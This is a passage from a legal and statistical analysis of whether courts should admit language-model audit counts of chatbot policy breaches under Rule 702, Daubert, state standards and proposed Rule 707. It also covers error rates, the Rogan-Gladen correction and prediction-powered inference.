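| 702(b): sufficient facts or data | Which conversations did the model read, who chose them, and do they match the period and chatbot versions in the complaint? |
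| 702(c): reliable methods | What reason is there to think that this model, with this prompt, can tell a breach from a permitted answer? |
| 702(d): reliable application | Did the team follow its own protocol, and does the opinion claim more than the results support? |
| Testing | Has anyone compared the model's labels with reference labels for conversations about doses? |
| Peer review and publication | Have outside researchers examined this method, or only a similar one? |
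| Error rate | How often does the model miss a breach, and how often does it flag a harmless reply? |
| Standards and controls | Who wrote the prompt, when did they stop changing it, and what rules governed model settings and doubtful cases? |
| General acceptance | Who relies on counts like this one when no lawsuit is involved? |

Testing should be the attorney general's strongest *Daubert* factor, because a language model's labels are easy to test. The factor is whether a technique "can be or has been" tested, but an attorney general who skipped such an easy test will have trouble explaining why.

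Peer review is harder to satisfy. Developers replace models faster than journals publish, so the published research may concern an older model doing a different task. A good paper on language models that sort customer complaints would give some support to the general approach but very little to the dosing prompt. Publication isn't essential, so the judge can excuse the gap if the state has done good testing of its own.

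The company's own conduct may help the attorney general show general acceptance. If the company uses language models to monitor its chatbot, it would struggle to argue that nobody in the industry trusts them. It could fairly reply that it uses them to pick out conversations for a person to check, where a false alarm takes a minute of that person's time, and that nobody in the industry would publish the raw number of flags as a count of breaches. If that reply is true, *Kumho Tire*'s comparison with ordinary professional practice favors the company on this point.

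The judge's questions depend on the kind of finding. If the state claims that a fault in the chatbot caused an overdose, the judge will ask whether the expert addressed the obvious alternative explanations. The committee's 2000 note lists doing so as a further sign of reliability, and *Engilis* is a close parallel. An auditing model that confidently names one cause has not ruled out the others, and neither has an expert who adopts its explanation. If the state claims that 3,000 incident reports show a pattern, condition (b) becomes the main obstacle, because the expert must justify treating those reports as evidence about everyone who uses the chatbot.

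### What the proponent does not have to show

Neither Rule 702 nor *Daubert* sets a maximum error rate. The judge asks what the rate is and whether the opinion takes account of it. A fairly inaccurate model could therefore support a cautious estimate, while a more accurate one could fail to support a bold claim. A fixed limit would make rulings easier to predict, but it would probably be worse overall because the harm caused by a given error rate depends on how rare breaches are.

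The attorney general doesn't have to prove that 5,000 is the right number. In its note, the committee quotes an appeals court as saying that the requirement of reliability "is lower than the merits standard of correctness". If the company's expert uses a different prompt and finds 900 breaches, the judge may admit both counts and let the jury choose between them. The statistician doesn't need to have used the best available method or read every relevant study. In its 2023 note, the committee also tells judges not to "nitpick" opinions in search of perfect wording.

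The text of Rule 702 doesn't require anyone to explain how the auditing model works internally. *Kumho Tire* gives the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. The tester presumably can't explain how the nose does this, but anyone who doubts the skill can test it with unlabeled bottles. Similarly, good results on conversations with known answers could be evidence that a language model is reliable. The analogy has limits, since a model that does well on short, plain exchanges may do badly on long or sarcastic ones. The expert must also explain why the results justify relying on the model in the case at hand, because the judge can't simply take the expert's word for it.

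The committee observed in 2000 that excluding expert testimony is the exception rather than the rule. This observation about outcomes is compatible with the Ninth Circuit's view that there is no presumption of admission, since most experts may be admitted because most proponents can meet the burden.

### Trials without a jury

Courts screen evidence largely to keep jurors from overvaluing it, but state enforcement cases often have no jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), for example, the California Supreme Court held that the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws give no right to a jury, even when the government seeks civil penalties.

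In trials without a jury, federal judges often admit disputed expert testimony provisionally, hear it and rule on its reliability at the end. The usual justification, which the Eleventh Circuit gave in *United States v. Brown* (2005), is that judges have less need to screen evidence when they are screening it only for themselves. This is sensible up to a point. A judge may find it hard to disregard a vivid figure such as 5,000 after hearing it, but a judge, unlike a jury, has to give reasons for the decision.

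The reliability requirement still applies when a judge decides without a jury. In *UGI Sunbury LLC v. A Permanent Easement for 1.7575 Acres* (2020), the Third Circuit overturned a judge's land valuation because it relied on speculative expert testimony. *Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Tyson Foods* (2009) is closer to the dosing case. Oklahoma sought an urgent order to stop poultry companies from spreading chicken waste on farmland, and its experts had a new method for tracing bacteria in the water back to poultry. The Tenth Circuit accepted that a judge has more leeway with doubtful evidence when there is no jury, but it upheld the trial judge's refusal to rely on the experts, partly because nobody outside the lawsuit had tested their work. A judge could similarly admit an attorney general's count from an untested prompt, then decline to rely on it and rule against the attorney general.

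### State courts

The states suing OpenAI sued in their own courts, where Rule 702 applies only to the extent that state law has adopted it. Many states have adopted a standard close to *Daubert*. Florida's legislature did so in 2013, but the state's supreme court rejected the change in 2018 before adopting it in 2019. A state that follows *Daubert* may not have adopted the 2023 wording of Rule 702, so the company's lawyers should check the state's text before quoting *Engilis* to the judge.

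California, New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania still use versions of the *Frye* general acceptance test, usually only for new scientific techniques. The outcome may depend on how the judge describes the technique. If the judge calls it "using a language model to classify text", the attorney general can point to many researchers and companies that do so, and the court could admit a count that nobody has tested. A narrower description, such as "using this model and prompt to count breaches of a medical dosing policy", could keep out even a count that the state has tested well, because almost nobody outside the case has an opinion on that technique. A judge might also decide that reading and sorting text is not a scientific technique, and then *Frye* would not apply.

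California adds some protection, which matters because the private suits over ChatGPT and self-harm are in its courts. *People v. Kelly* (1976) requires the proponent of a new scientific technique to show that it is generally accepted and that the people who used it followed correct procedures in the particular case. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court told judges to exclude speculative opinions of any kind, and upheld the exclusion of an expert who had projected that a small dental implant company would have become a market leader. An opponent who can't exclude an audit under *Kelly* could still argue under *Sargon* that its count is speculative.

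Iowa, which is also suing OpenAI, leaves more to the judge. Its supreme court held in *Leaf v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (1999) that trial judges may use the Daubert factors in complex cases but don't have to. OpenAI could ask an Iowa judge to require an error rate, but the judge could leave that question to the jury.

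## What proposed Rule 707 would add, and where it stands

A party can avoid Rule 702 by offering AI output with a certificate or through a lay witness instead of calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's four conditions to the output itself.

The idea for Rule 707 came from Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, according to the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Furman explains that the committee preferred a new rule to amending Rule 702 again, partly because it had amended that rule in 2023 and partly because a passage about machines would be too specific for a rule that covers every kind of expert. Rule 707 would not change anything for an attorney general who calls the statistician as a witness.

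### The two drafts

The committee published a first draft for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026 after reading the responses.

| | Draft published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same evidence | "A product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert, on the same condition |
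| Test | A cross-reference to Rule 702(a)-(d) | The same four conditions, written out |
| Need for an expert | Not mentioned in the rule | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Exemptions | "Simple scientific instruments", such as an electronic scale | Facts that a court may judicially notice |
| Notice to the opponent | Left to the committee's note | A condition of admission |
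| Definition of the technology | None | Taken from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 |

A judge takes judicial notice of a fact by accepting it without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Capra's example is a distance taken from Google Maps. The attorney general could not plausibly claim this exemption for 5,000 disputed labels.

People disagreed most about the role of the expert. The committee considered one version that always required an expert to satisfy the judge, and a stricter one that also required an expert at trial, which would have made the rule almost identical to Rule 702. It preferred the version in the table. Roth pointed out that a proponent could perhaps "provide" an expert by filing a written statement, as parties sometimes do in hearings on expert evidence. The attorney general might therefore persuade the judge with the statistician's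 affidavit, then show the jury the count without calling a witness whom the company could cross-examine.

The committee addresses that problem through the warning to jurors in its draft note. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) records a tentative decision to endorse such an instruction. Under the wording at the time, the judge would tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable, or unreliable, because a machine produced it. The redraft omits "or unreliable", so the warning now favors the party opposing the evidence.

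### The draft note's checklist

The committee writes a note for each new rule, and judges often consult these notes when applying the rule. The note to the redraft lists five matters that a judge would usually consider. Two were in the earlier draft, and the committee added the other three after Roth and another commenter proposed them in similar words.

**Representative inputs.** The judge should ask whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid result, for example whether the training data represent the population in the case. That example suits facial recognition. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match from a database made up mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets. This is harder to judge for a general-purpose language model, because its developer trained it on an enormous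 amount of text and may not disclose what was in it. The company would do better to examine the other inputs, the conversations and the prompt. The earlier note included a sentence directing judges to the information entered into the system, but the redraft omits it.

**Validation in similar circumstances.** A test on short English conversations about painkillers would be weak support for labels on long Spanish conversations about insulin.

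The judge should review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output. Exact reproduction may be impossible with a language model, which can give a different label on a second run. The New York City Bar Association asked whether courts would treat this variation as inherently unreliable or accept some of it, and the note contains no answer. It is probably sensible to measure how often the labels change and include that in the uncertainty of the count. An opponent who has the prompt, the model version and the original labels can still audit a result that no longer repeats exactly.

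**Independent evaluation.** The judge should ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and outside evaluators have access to it. In an audit, it is unclear who counts as the developer, because one company built the model and the attorney general's staff wrote the prompt. Outside tests of the model's general abilities don't evaluate the prompt. Access should be easier than with specialized forensic software, since the chatbot company can usually pay to use a commercial model.

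**Information for the opponent.** The opponent should have enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose. Roth had suggested asking whether the system's owner had disclosed this information. The committee's version depends on what the opponent received, so the developer's secrecy about its model would be a poor excuse for the attorney general.

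### When nobody can explain the result

The note also covers systems whose results nobody can explain. The committee attributes the problem to machines that have learned to program themselves, a loose description of training. During training, a developer's software adjusts a vast number of parameters, and no one can fully trace a particular label back through them. This is true of every current language model, so the passage would apply to every AI-derived audit finding.

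If nobody can explain the process, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome the problem by showing how the developers trained the machine and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The redraft adds that the proponent must do this "through an expert". This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same note, which allows a proponent without an expert to rely on convincing validation tests and objective studies. If judges take the addition literally, a language model could almost never qualify for the exception.

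Evidence of how the developer trained the model may also be unavailable. The attorney general's statistician knows only what the developer has published, and the developer might be the company the attorney general is suing. But evidence about training is much less useful here than evidence about errors.

Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito would not accept testing as a substitute for an explanation. According to Capra's summary, their *Machines Like Me* (2024) argues that *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method as well as its results, so a judge who can't trace how a neural network reached its answer should exclude that answer. Their example is a system that learned to recognize pictures of horses by finding a copyright tag that appeared only on those pictures.

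Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney think good independent testing should be enough (*Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, 2025, also summarized by Capra). They borrow a question from two AI textbook writers, who ask whether you would rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of its safety, or one that has completed 100 flights but has no guaranteed explanation. But Feigenson and Carney found no published tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

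Feigenson and Carney have the better argument for audits, because checking a sample of labels takes little work and an explanation of a neural network is rarely complete. But the system in the horse example would have passed any test that used pictures from the same source. An auditing model that flags every reply containing a milligram figure would likewise score well if none of the permitted replies in the test contained one. A low error rate can make up for the missing explanation only if the test includes the hard cases that occur in the logs.

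### Whether the rule would cover the dosing count

Both drafts apply only if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same evidence. This condition may be the attorney general's best basis for arguing that the rule does not apply. The company published its dosing policy for ordinary readers, and an ordinary reader could compare a conversation with the policy and say whether the chatbot complied. The attorney general could argue that if the auditing model did only that, its labels are not equivalent to expert testimony.

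The argument is fairly good for one conversation but weak for the count, because assessing the accuracy of a million labels takes specialized knowledge. Some policy questions may also require medical knowledge. Capra expects courts to face AI summaries of voluminous evidence, among other things, by the end of 2028, but this doesn't settle whether the rule covers every such summary.

Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that a plain copy of a phone's contents made with Cellebrite software may need no expert. If someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in the copied data, she would apply Rule 702's requirements to the result. By the same reasoning, Rule 707 would cover the labels but not the stored conversations or a count of those containing "ibuprofen".

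The redraft also requires the evidence to be a product of artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An attorney general probably could not avoid the rule by arguing that a label in a spreadsheet influences no environment. The definition depends on what the system can do, and a general-purpose language model can make recommendations even if no one uses it for that. The committee also tells judges to consider another part of the 2020 act, which describes AI systems as using inference to formulate options for "information or action", and a label marking a reply as a policy breach is such information.

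If the rule covers the count, the attorney general would prepare for trial differently under the two drafts. Under the August 2025 text, the attorney general could offer the labels through the investigator, along with a validation study, and argue that the study meets Rule 702's conditions. The redraft would require an expert except in exceptional circumstances. Once the attorney general had found and prepared an expert, there would usually be little reason not to call that person at trial, so the redraft's main effect might be that proponents go back to offering expert testimony under Rule 702.

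Either draft would also prevent the company from using a records custodian to prove a reassuring count from its own monitoring software, if the count is the equivalent of expert testimony. Neither draft clearly addresses a person's statement that repeats a model's result. For example, a regulator might write in an investigative report, or a safety manager in an email, that the chatbot breached its policy 5,000 times. The company could call these statements products of artificial intelligence, but a judge could reasonably reply that a person produced them.

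### Objections and replies

Capra counts 59 written comments on Rule 707. Three supported the August 2025 draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee's agenda mentions more than 70 comments, but that probably includes the 15 on another rule published at the same time.

The Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply to AI evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) attributes the same objection to the American Bar Association. Capra's summary lists no comment from that association. The association may have stated its view elsewhere, or LexVisio may have confused it with the American Board of Trial Advocates, which told the committee that the rule was premature.

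Capra replies, convincingly, that none of the rules the department relies on is a proper test of reliability. Authentication has a low standard of proof, and Rule 611(a) is about managing witnesses and the presentation of evidence. Several appeals courts have told judges to assume that evidence is true when they weigh it under Rule 403. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), for example, the Ninth Circuit held that a judge was wrong to exclude a birth certificate under Rule 403 for being untrustworthy. A judge who followed *Evans* could not use Rule 403 to exclude the dosing count merely because the labels seemed inaccurate.

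The department's argument that the rule is premature is stronger. It told the committee that it had seen only a handful of anecdotal cases, and the Federal Magistrate Judges Association also wanted to wait to see what problems arose. Owens answered that public defenders already encounter AI conclusions introduced through police officers who can't explain them. Both accounts may be right, since criminal lawyers seem to meet the problem much more often than civil lawyers do. Among the commenters who addressed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it too early. Capra's best reply is that rulemaking is slow, so if the committee waits for many bad rulings, courts will then go years without a rule.

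The department also worries that hearings will focus on tools instead of individual opinions. One ruling on a tool could then affect many later cases, which would encourage parties to litigate strategically. Audits should be less exposed to this problem, because a ruling that a model labeled dosing conversations reliably would be weak evidence that the same model is reliable with a different prompt.

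The most common complaint was that "machine-generated evidence" is too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said the phrase could include "every type of machine imaginable", and others mentioned dashcam videos, fetal heart monitors and trucking logs. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, thought the phrase was poorly targeted at AI. Capra answers that none of these examples would fall under the rule, because recording a road, for instance, is not expert work. He is right about the text, but if so many lawyers misread the draft, judges may too. The committee changed the phrase and dropped the exemption for simple instruments, which critics had called vague.

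Roth had argued that the rule should cover any sufficiently analytical conclusion from an algorithm, whether or not the algorithm used machine learning. Under the redraft's narrower wording, if a state scored conversations with a long list of handwritten rules, the parties would have to argue over whether that program was AI, even though its errors could be just as serious. The department is still dissatisfied because many forensic tools combine AI with other software, and the redraft's definition differs from the one the department uses.

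Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would lead to more unreliable evidence at trial. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporations and defense lawyers, added that cautions in a committee note can't control a permissive rule. Roth answers that current law already lets a party offer an AI system's conclusions without an expert, and that Rule 707 would add a requirement where there is none. That description of the law is correct. The critics were also reasonable to worry about how lawyers would read the text, and the committee responded by putting the expert requirement into the rule itself.

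Several groups wanted standards for AI independent of Rule 702. The Center for Democracy & Technology and five other organizations argued that a model's reliability depends on different things, such as good training data, from the knowledge and experience that help make a human expert reliable. A written submission that U.S. Courts published for the first hearing objected to making readers translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". Capra thinks Rule 702 is flexible enough, and points to *Jackson v. NuVasive* and *Matter of Weber*, where courts rejected experts' calculations that relied on poorly explained AI tools.

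His stronger argument is that the two rules should be consistent, because Rule 702 already governs a model's output when an expert relies on it. If Rule 707 had different standards, the dosing count might pass with the statistician testifying and fail without the statistician, or the reverse, even though the labels would be the same. The redraft copies Rule 702's conditions and puts the AI-specific questions in the note, which gives the critics some of what they wanted without creating a second test.

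Both civil liberties advocates and lawyers' associations supported the rule. The American Civil Liberties Union strongly favored it because prosecutors offer results through police officers who know only how to operate a tool. The New York City Bar Association said it was time for such a rule, and the American College of Trial Lawyers called it "necessary and advisable". The ACLU and the City Bar wanted the rule to always require an expert. The ACLU reasoned that nobody can cross-examine a document, and that the documents often come from a vendor that wants to keep the government's business. Capra resisted an absolute requirement because he expects people will find more ways to validate AI output without an expert's explanation.

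### Bellin's alternative: treat the output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes to fill the same gap with the hearsay rule. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article. Bellin thinks the existing rules work well when an expert testifies, but observes that no rule directly prohibits a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

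If AI output were hearsay, judges would exclude it by default. The investigator could not repeat the labels to prove that the chatbot breached its policy, and the company would not need to show anything about the labels' error rate. The attorney general could still call the statistician, whose method would have to satisfy Rule 702. An advantage of this approach is that every trial lawyer knows the hearsay rule.

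Treating machine output as hearsay would also require changing or reinterpreting the law, because the federal rules define a hearsay statement as a person's assertion. The hearsay exceptions would cause further problems. If the company's monitoring results qualified as business records, the attorney general would have to show that they were untrustworthy, whereas under Rule 707 the company would have to prove that they were reliable. A party with a well-tested count and no expert might turn to Rule 807, an exception for hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. The judge would then have to assess reliability anyway, with less guidance than the draft note to Rule 707 provides.

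### From publication to the Boston meeting

The committee recommended publishing Rule 707 at its May 2, 2025, meeting, as Furman reported that month. The Standing Committee, which supervises that committee, approved publication in June, and the draft came out in August. Thirteen witnesses testified at hearings on January 15 and 29, 2026, and the comment period closed on February 16.

On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed that the redraft differed so much from the published text that it would need a second round of public comment, but decided not to seek comments yet. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested that technology experts and lawyers examine the draft first. The committee set aside part of its fall meeting for this and for a separate draft rule on deepfakes. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gives the date and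 place as October 15 in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the session as an evaluation of whether the two rules are necessary at all.

What the committee decided in Boston remains unclear. Its report on its November 2025 meeting appeared in the Standing Committee's papers for January 2026, so an official account of the Boston meeting may appear by January 2027. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The article is undated and may predate the meeting. The August 2025 text did not survive public comment, as Bellin writes of the federal proposal in his abstract, but the committee took the redraft to Boston.

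Capra had calculated that a version republished in 2026 would take effect on December 1, 2028. The decision to wait adds at least a year, so a federal rule could not apply before December 2029. Until then, the chatbot company can suggest the draft note's checklist to a judge as a sensible set of questions, but the judge doesn't have to ask them.

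## Working out the error rate of a finding

Under *Daubert*, judges should consider a technique's "known or potential rate of error", but the opinion doesn't define the phrase, and a language model that labels logs has several error rates. In the dosing case, the attorney general might truthfully tell the judge that the auditing model labels about 99% of conversations correctly, and the company might truthfully reply that about 69% of the breaches the model reported were not breaches.

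### How both sides can be right

In this example, exactly 5,000 of the million conversations breached the dosing policy. Nobody in the courtroom would know this number, but we can use it to check each method. The model flags 90% of the real breaches and leaves 99% of the other conversations unflagged. A table of such results is called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
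| Real breach | 4,500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 5,000 |
| No breach | 9,950 (false positives) | 985,050 (true negatives) | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The model's raw count would be 14,450, nearly three times the true number. If the attorney general's statistician testifies to about 5,000, the statistician must have already corrected the raw count, and the company should ask how.

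Four rates come out of the matrix:

| Rate | Formula | In the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | true positives / all real breaches | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% |
| Specificity | true negatives / all non-breaches | 985,050 / 995,000 = 99% |
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) / all conversations | 989,550 / 1,000,000 = about 99% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | true positives / all flags | 4,500 / 14,450 = about 31% |

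Accuracy is the least informative of these when breaches are rare. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate here, slightly better than the model, but would find no breaches. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the "up to 99.8% accuracy" that the Raine family's complaint quotes for OpenAI's moderation tool.

### Rare breaches and false alarms

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, which is the share of conversations that contain a real breach. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

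positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With sensitivity and specificity fixed at 90% and 99%, the result changes enormously as breaches become rarer.

| Real breaches in a million conversations | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 54,500 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 14,450 | 31% |
| 500 | 10,445 | 4% |
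| 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

A chatbot that never broke the policy would still produce 10,000 flags. The count would be nearly the same with 500 breaches as with none, so an expert who reports flags without a specificity figure has said very little about the chatbot.

Base rates in real logs can be well below the 0.5% in the dosing case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity searched for the psychosis or mania messages, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

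A better tool can reduce false alarms without finding anything new. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes an image classifier for child sexual abuse material that, by OpenAI's estimate, would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. At one company that tried the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Those outcomes aren't strictly comparable, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone, but they suggest that it is risky to apply a positive predictive value from one organization's records to another's.

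### Correcting the count

The flags are a mixture of real breaches that the model caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Everything here except the true rate can be measured, so the equation can be solved for it:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the dosing logs, it gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005, or 5,000 conversations. The statistician gets the right total without knowing which flags are correct.

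In practice, the statistician has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose human readers identified 1,000 conversations as non-breaches and the model wrongly flagged 10 of them. The measured false alarm rate is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54% to 1.83%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The 95% level is a scientific convention, and Rule 702 doesn't require it.) If the real false alarm rate is 0.54%, the corrected count is about 10,000. If it is 1.83%, false alarms alone would exceed the 14,450 flags. The formula would then produce a negative number, which the statistician would have to report as zero. Even a test on 1,000 conversations therefore leaves the count anywhere between zero and about 10,000.

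Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected rate is 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, and the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from zero to nearly 10%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object to intervals that treat a test's sensitivity and specificity as known, because researchers always have to estimate them from data.

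Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and include this uncertainty. Their variance formula is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here p is the flag rate, n is the number of conversations the model read, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labeled non-breaches and breaches. If the state tested the model on 1,000 non-breaches and 200 breaches, the specificity term would account for more than 99% of the uncertainty inside the square brackets. Running the model on another million conversations would barely reduce that uncertainty. To narrow the range to about 4,000 to 6,000, the state would need about 54,000 labeled non-breaches,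 which would take 900 hours to read at a minute each.

### Reading a sample of the flags

The attorney general's readers could support a large part of the claim with much less work. They could take 400 of the 14,450 flags at random and decide whether each is a real breach, which would take less than seven hours. If they confirm 124, or 31%, the 95% interval is about 26.7% to 35.7%. Multiplying by 14,450 gives about 3,850 to 5,160 real breaches among the flagged conversations, a range that includes the true number, 4,500. This works better than the specificity test because every false alarm is among the 14,450 flags, whereas the specificity test involves multiplying an estimate of a small error rate by nearly a million.

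This range leaves out the breaches the model missed. It still supports a minimum, since missed breaches can only raise the total, and "at least about 3,850" may be enough for the attorney general to show that the company often broke its promise. An expert who wants to give a total also has to estimate the missed breaches.

Missed breaches are harder to estimate. Only 500 of the 985,550 unflagged conversations are breaches, so readers who check 400 of them at random will probably find none. By the rule of three, if n random checks turn up no errors, the error rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no errors in n checks would be only about 5%. With 400 checks, the upper limit is 0.75%, or about 7,400 missed breaches.

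The rule also applies when an expert testifies that a model made no errors in testing. A model with no false alarms on 300 harmless conversations could still have a false alarm rate as high as 1%, which would produce nearly 10,000 false flags in the dosing logs. When testing has found no errors, this upper limit is probably the most sensible reading of *Daubert*'s "potential" rate.

When a company reports finding no breaches, the reliability of that finding depends on its monitoring model's sensitivity, the share of actual breaches the model catches. A model that caught all 30 known breaches in a test could still be missing about one in ten.

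### Matching the rate to the claim

For a claim about one conversation, the relevant rate is positive predictive value. In the dosing logs, a flagged conversation has about a 31% chance of containing a breach, so the flag alone doesn't show that a breach is more likely than not. This matters mainly when nobody can read the conversation, perhaps because the company deleted the text and kept only the label. The attorney general would then need other evidence, or a reason to think this flag was more reliable than most, such as a high confidence score if testing had shown that flags with high scores are more often correct.

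A low positive predictive value doesn't undermine the total in the same way. If a sound sample shows that 31% of the flags are right, the expert can multiply the number of flags by 31%. The total is unreliable when nobody has measured the error, or when the measurement is too imprecise. It can also be unreliable when the positive predictive value is high. A model that flagged only the 500 most blatant conversations, and was right about 495 of them, would have a positive predictive value of 99% but miss about 90% of the breaches.

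These rates measure how often a label matches what a careful reader would say about the text, not how often a model is right about cause. To measure errors in causal claims, researchers would need incidents whose causes they had established independently, perhaps by introducing faults on purpose, and would then count how often the model named the right cause. When a finding claims a pattern across incident reports, the Rogan-Gladen correction can adjust the count for mislabeled reports, but not for incidents that nobody reported.

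### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference is the best known of the newer ways to combine a few human labels with many model labels. In the applications tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals that ignored the model's errors missed the true value every time.

In the dosing case, readers would label 2,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole million. A typical sample would contain 10 real breaches, nine of them flagged by the model, plus about 20 false alarms. The model would therefore flag 29 of the 2,000 conversations, or 1.45%, while the readers would find breaches in 0.5%, so the model overstates the breach rate by 0.95 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 1.445% the model flagged in the full logs gives an estimate of 0.495%, or 4,950 breaches. This method doesn't require calculating sensitivity or specificity, and it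 works even if the model is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias directly.

The simple version does have a flaw when breaches are rare. The model's false alarms add so much noise that the estimate above would be less precise than the readers' own 0.5%. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this with an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in all the logs − model's rate in the sample)

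Setting λ to zero ignores the model, and setting it to one gives the original method. The best value for the dosing logs is about 0.31. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

The saving can be modest. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the model's labels explain. For the dosing logs R² is about 0.28, so the model reduces the reading by roughly a quarter. Readers still spend most of their time on conversations that are clearly not breaches. Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately, and weighting the results accordingly, would make better use of their time.

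Lee and colleagues also ask when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than having people label the same number of records. By their formula, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth using only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better, and none beat human labeling alone, though a model did on an easier benchmark. The dosing model would also fail this test, despite its higher specificity, because breaches are so rare. If the state can afford only 1,000 human labels, it may do better to use them on a random sample of conversations, or on the flags, than on measuring specificity.

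The Rogan-Gladen correction has an important advantage when the human-labeled sample has a different rate of breaches from the logs. A state that wants to test sensitivity will often collect extra breaches, since 1,000 random conversations would contain only about five. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the sample resembles the logs, including in how common breaches are, and Lee and colleagues show that its estimates become biased when the rates differ. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stays valid as long as the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Company lawyers should therefore ask how the state chose the labeled conversations before they argue about the formula. They should also ask how many users those conversations came from, because the theory behind prediction-powered inference mostly assumes independent records, and 50 conversations with the same user about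 the same prescription are not independent.

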